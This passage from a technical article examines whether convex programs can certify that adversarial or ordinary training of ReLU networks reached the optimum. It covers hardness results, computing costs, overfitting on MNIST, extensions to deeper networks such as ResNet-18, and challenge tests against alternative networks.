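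Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, did bound the distance, for ordinary training. They object that the theorem of Bai and colleagues needs a very wide network and leaves the relative error unclear. Their own result assumes that every input coordinate is an independent Gaussian random number and that n/d, the number of examples per dimension, stays constant. If the sample is large enough, then with high probability

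optimum ≤ sampled optimum ≤ C√(log 2n) × optimum

for some constant C of at least 1. Such a result would also supply the missing lower bound, since dividing the sampled optimum by C√(log 2n) gives a value that the true optimum can't be below. For 600 examples, the square root is about 2.7, but the theorem doesn't specify C. The sample size it requires is also large. With 600 examples in 147 dimensions and a 5% allowance for failure, the network would need over 27,000 neurons. Photographs aren't independent Gaussian noise either, and the theorem doesn't cover the extra conditions for adversarial training.

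Kim and Pilanci also prove a similar bound for gradient descent from a random start, if fewer than half of the initial activation patterns change during training. This may help explain why gradient descent often works well on ordinary training problems. But the bound includes an unspecified factor, so it can't be used to check whether a particular run succeeded.

### Why a lower bound is hard to compute

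The dual of the ordinary training problem for a fixed perturbed training set can give a lower bound on R*, but its multipliers must satisfy a condition for every possible neuron. Wang and Pilanci (2023) showed in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* that even checking this condition can be hard.

The reason is easiest to see when every label is +1. A neuron is on for some subset of the inputs. To find the neuron that correlates most strongly with the multipliers, we multiply each input by its multiplier and look for the subset with the longest vector sum. With 600 inputs, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ subsets. Wang and Pilanci show that this search has the form of Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the links between them.

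Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a two-layer ReLU network whose penalised loss is within about 0.6% of the optimum. This theorem concerns the worst possible datasets, and it leaves room for useful certificates because detecting a failed run often requires much less precision. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, PGD training ended with a loss at least 26% above the optimum.

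If inputs with the same label never have a negative inner product, and inputs with different labels never have a positive one, a small convex program finds the exact optimum. If only the condition on different labels holds, a polynomial-time method gives a lower bound of at least about 80% of the optimum. Neither result applies to raw images, because pixel values are never negative and so two images of different classes usually have a positive inner product. Subtracting the average image would make some of these products negative, but rarely all of them.

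The same difficulty arises for networks with infinitely many neurons. Infinite width makes training a convex problem, but a dual certificate must still satisfy a condition for every possible neuron. *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which such a certificate guarantees that a solution to the ordinary training problem is optimal.

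### Computing time

The adversarial convex program took slightly less time than PGD training on the bird and ship images (1,544 seconds against 1,764). It had 10,584 variables and 43,200 constraints. With 36 patterns and all 10,000 training images of the two classes at full resolution, it would have about 221,000 variables and 720,000 constraints. Bai and colleagues used a general-purpose solver whose time per step grows with the cube of the problem's size. If the total time grew with the cube of the number of variables, it would rise from 26 minutes to over five months.

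For ordinary training, they developed a faster method based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the program into smaller problems and solves them in turn. Most of these problems can be solved with simple formulas, and all of them can when the loss is squared. For a fixed number of patterns, the time per step grows linearly with the number of training examples. In a larger CIFAR-10 experiment with 120 patterns, a variant of the method took 474.5 seconds on a laptop and 24.6 seconds on a graphics processor. However, all their adversarial results came from the slower solver.

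Kuelbs and colleagues adapted the adversarial ReLU program to graphics processors by replacing its conditions with penalties for violating them, so that standard deep-learning software can minimise the objective. They start from zero weights, which satisfy every condition, and report that violations stay negligible. But if any violation remains, the final objective is no longer a proven upper bound on the network's robust loss, so a certificate would require a separate check of the final weights.

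*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also uses a sampled convex program for a two-layer network, in a method for training models on people's preferences. It cites an earlier result that, under mild conditions, the sampled program has the same optimum as the full one. Anyone using the sampled program as a certificate would need to check that those conditions hold for their data.

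Limiting how many inputs each neuron uses also reduces computation. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this sharply reduces the number of patterns and can make exact convex training possible on large datasets. If each neuron in the bird and ship network could use only two of the 147 inputs, there would be at most about 13 million patterns instead of 10¹⁴³. The resulting optimum would apply only to these sparse networks, and R* for the full architecture could be lower.

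### A lower training loss and a worse classifier

Bai and colleagues also trained networks of at most 48 neurons, without an attacker, to distinguish twos from eights using 11,809 MNIST images. The losses in the table are totals over all the images and include the weight penalty.

| Loss function | Method | Training loss | Validation accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Back-propagation | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 |
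| Squared | General-purpose convex solver | 1.146 | 70.99% | 14,879 |
| Squared | ADMM, stopped early | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 |
| Cross-entropy | Back-propagation | 437.6 | 98.91% | 62 |
| Cross-entropy | General-purpose convex solver | 1.007 | 98.21% | 14,217 |
| Cross-entropy | ADMM, stopped early | 310.3 | 98.89% | 556 |

With the squared loss, back-propagation ended at least 421 above the optimum, so the outer minimisation clearly failed, although the loss looks less alarming per image, at about 0.036. The resulting network still classified almost 99% of new digits correctly, while the network with the far lower training loss managed only 71%. A certificate of optimality applies to the training loss and doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. Robust overfitting is an example of the same gap in adversarial training.

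Solving the problem almost exactly doesn't always cause such severe overfitting. With cross-entropy, the convex solver also reduced the loss by a factor of more than 400, but accuracy on new digits was only 0.7 percentage points lower than with back-propagation. The adversarial program on birds and ships improved both the training objective and test accuracy.

Bai and colleagues respond to the overfitting by stopping ADMM early, which gave slightly higher accuracy than back-propagation on MNIST with the squared loss. On a larger set of harder images, shrunken photographs of birds and ships, ADMM reached a much lower training loss than back-propagation (607.6 against 991.5) but lower validation accuracy (86.89% against 90.90%). They recommend the method mainly for tasks with plenty of training data, where a low training loss is more likely to mean good performance on new examples. Stopping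 early also gives up the proof of optimality, because ADMM hasn't yet reached the optimum.

### Deeper networks

The robust program covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Bai and colleagues argue that the same approach extends to deeper networks, since convex programs exist for ordinary training of several other architectures, including some two- and three-layer convolutional networks. They also suggest building a deep network from two-layer ones, training one layer at a time. Each step can have its own proof of optimality, but that proof treats the earlier layers as fixed, so changing all the layers together might still lower the loss.

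Kuelbs and colleagues kept most of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 fixed and replaced its last two layers with ones trained by convex adversarial training. When they used the penalty version of the ReLU program with 500 patterns and the full CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy on perturbed test images at ε = 8/255 rose from 17.0% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. A network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, reached 16.9% under the attack.

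These robustness figures are probably too high. Multi-step attacks usually reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy at this ε to almost zero, so a score of 17.0% suggests a weak attack. Kuelbs and colleagues describe only one attack, FGSM.

The certificate is also limited because it covers changes to the numbers that enter the last two layers, while the attacker changes pixels. In Kuelbs and colleagues' polynomial version, the convex program allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A pixel attack at ε = 8/255 can have a length of about 1.74, so the guarantee would cover every such attack only if the fixed layers shrank its length by a factor of at least 3.5. The training of those layers does not ensure this. Kuelbs and colleagues acknowledge that depth currently limits convex adversarial training and propose layer-by-layer training as future work.

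*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives an exact convex program for ordinary training of many-layer networks with the squared loss, provided they have no activation functions. The program's size doesn't depend on the number of layers or training examples. But the paper notes that a standard regression method already solves this problem directly, and presents the program's value as mainly structural.

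### Testing a trained network against alternatives

The argument that exposed the failure on birds and ships doesn't depend on convexity. Finding a network with the same architecture and a lower loss, by any method, proves that a run failed. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) turns this principle into a general test for ordinary training. The test keeps the architecture, data and loss fixed and constructs complete alternative networks by several procedures, such as refitting the last layer or a block of layers. If an alternative has a lower loss, the difference is a lower bound on the outer gap.

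When no alternative does better, researchers have shown only that the network does at least as well as the alternatives they tried. Yeganegi and colleagues construct a ReLU example in which training reaches the best possible last layer for the current earlier layers infinitely many times, yet still converges to weights that aren't globally optimal. The tests miss one direction in which the earlier layers could improve. Proofs that treat layers separately can miss such improvements too.

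For the squared loss, the tests can also bound the outer gap from above if they cover every direction in which the network's outputs could improve. This was checked on a version of ResNet-18 that learned to reproduce known outputs, so the optimum was known. Eight tests covered all 240 output directions under study, and the resulting bounds were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true gap. At that accuracy, a bound of 0.30 would mean a true gap of roughly 0.10 to 0.17. The adversarial convex program can't provide this kind of information about its own solution. The check also used a much deeper network, although on a task designed to have a known answer.

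Some training algorithms make such tests unnecessary because they provably reach the global optimum. Yeganegi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Akiyama for fully connected networks with the squared loss. The proof requires activation functions whose slope stays above a fixed positive number, which rules out ReLU.

Proving that adversarial training has failed requires an upper bound on an alternative network's robust loss that is below the attack loss of the network under test, as with the rescued runs described earlier. A lower attack loss on the alternative isn't enough, because the attack may be weaker on it.
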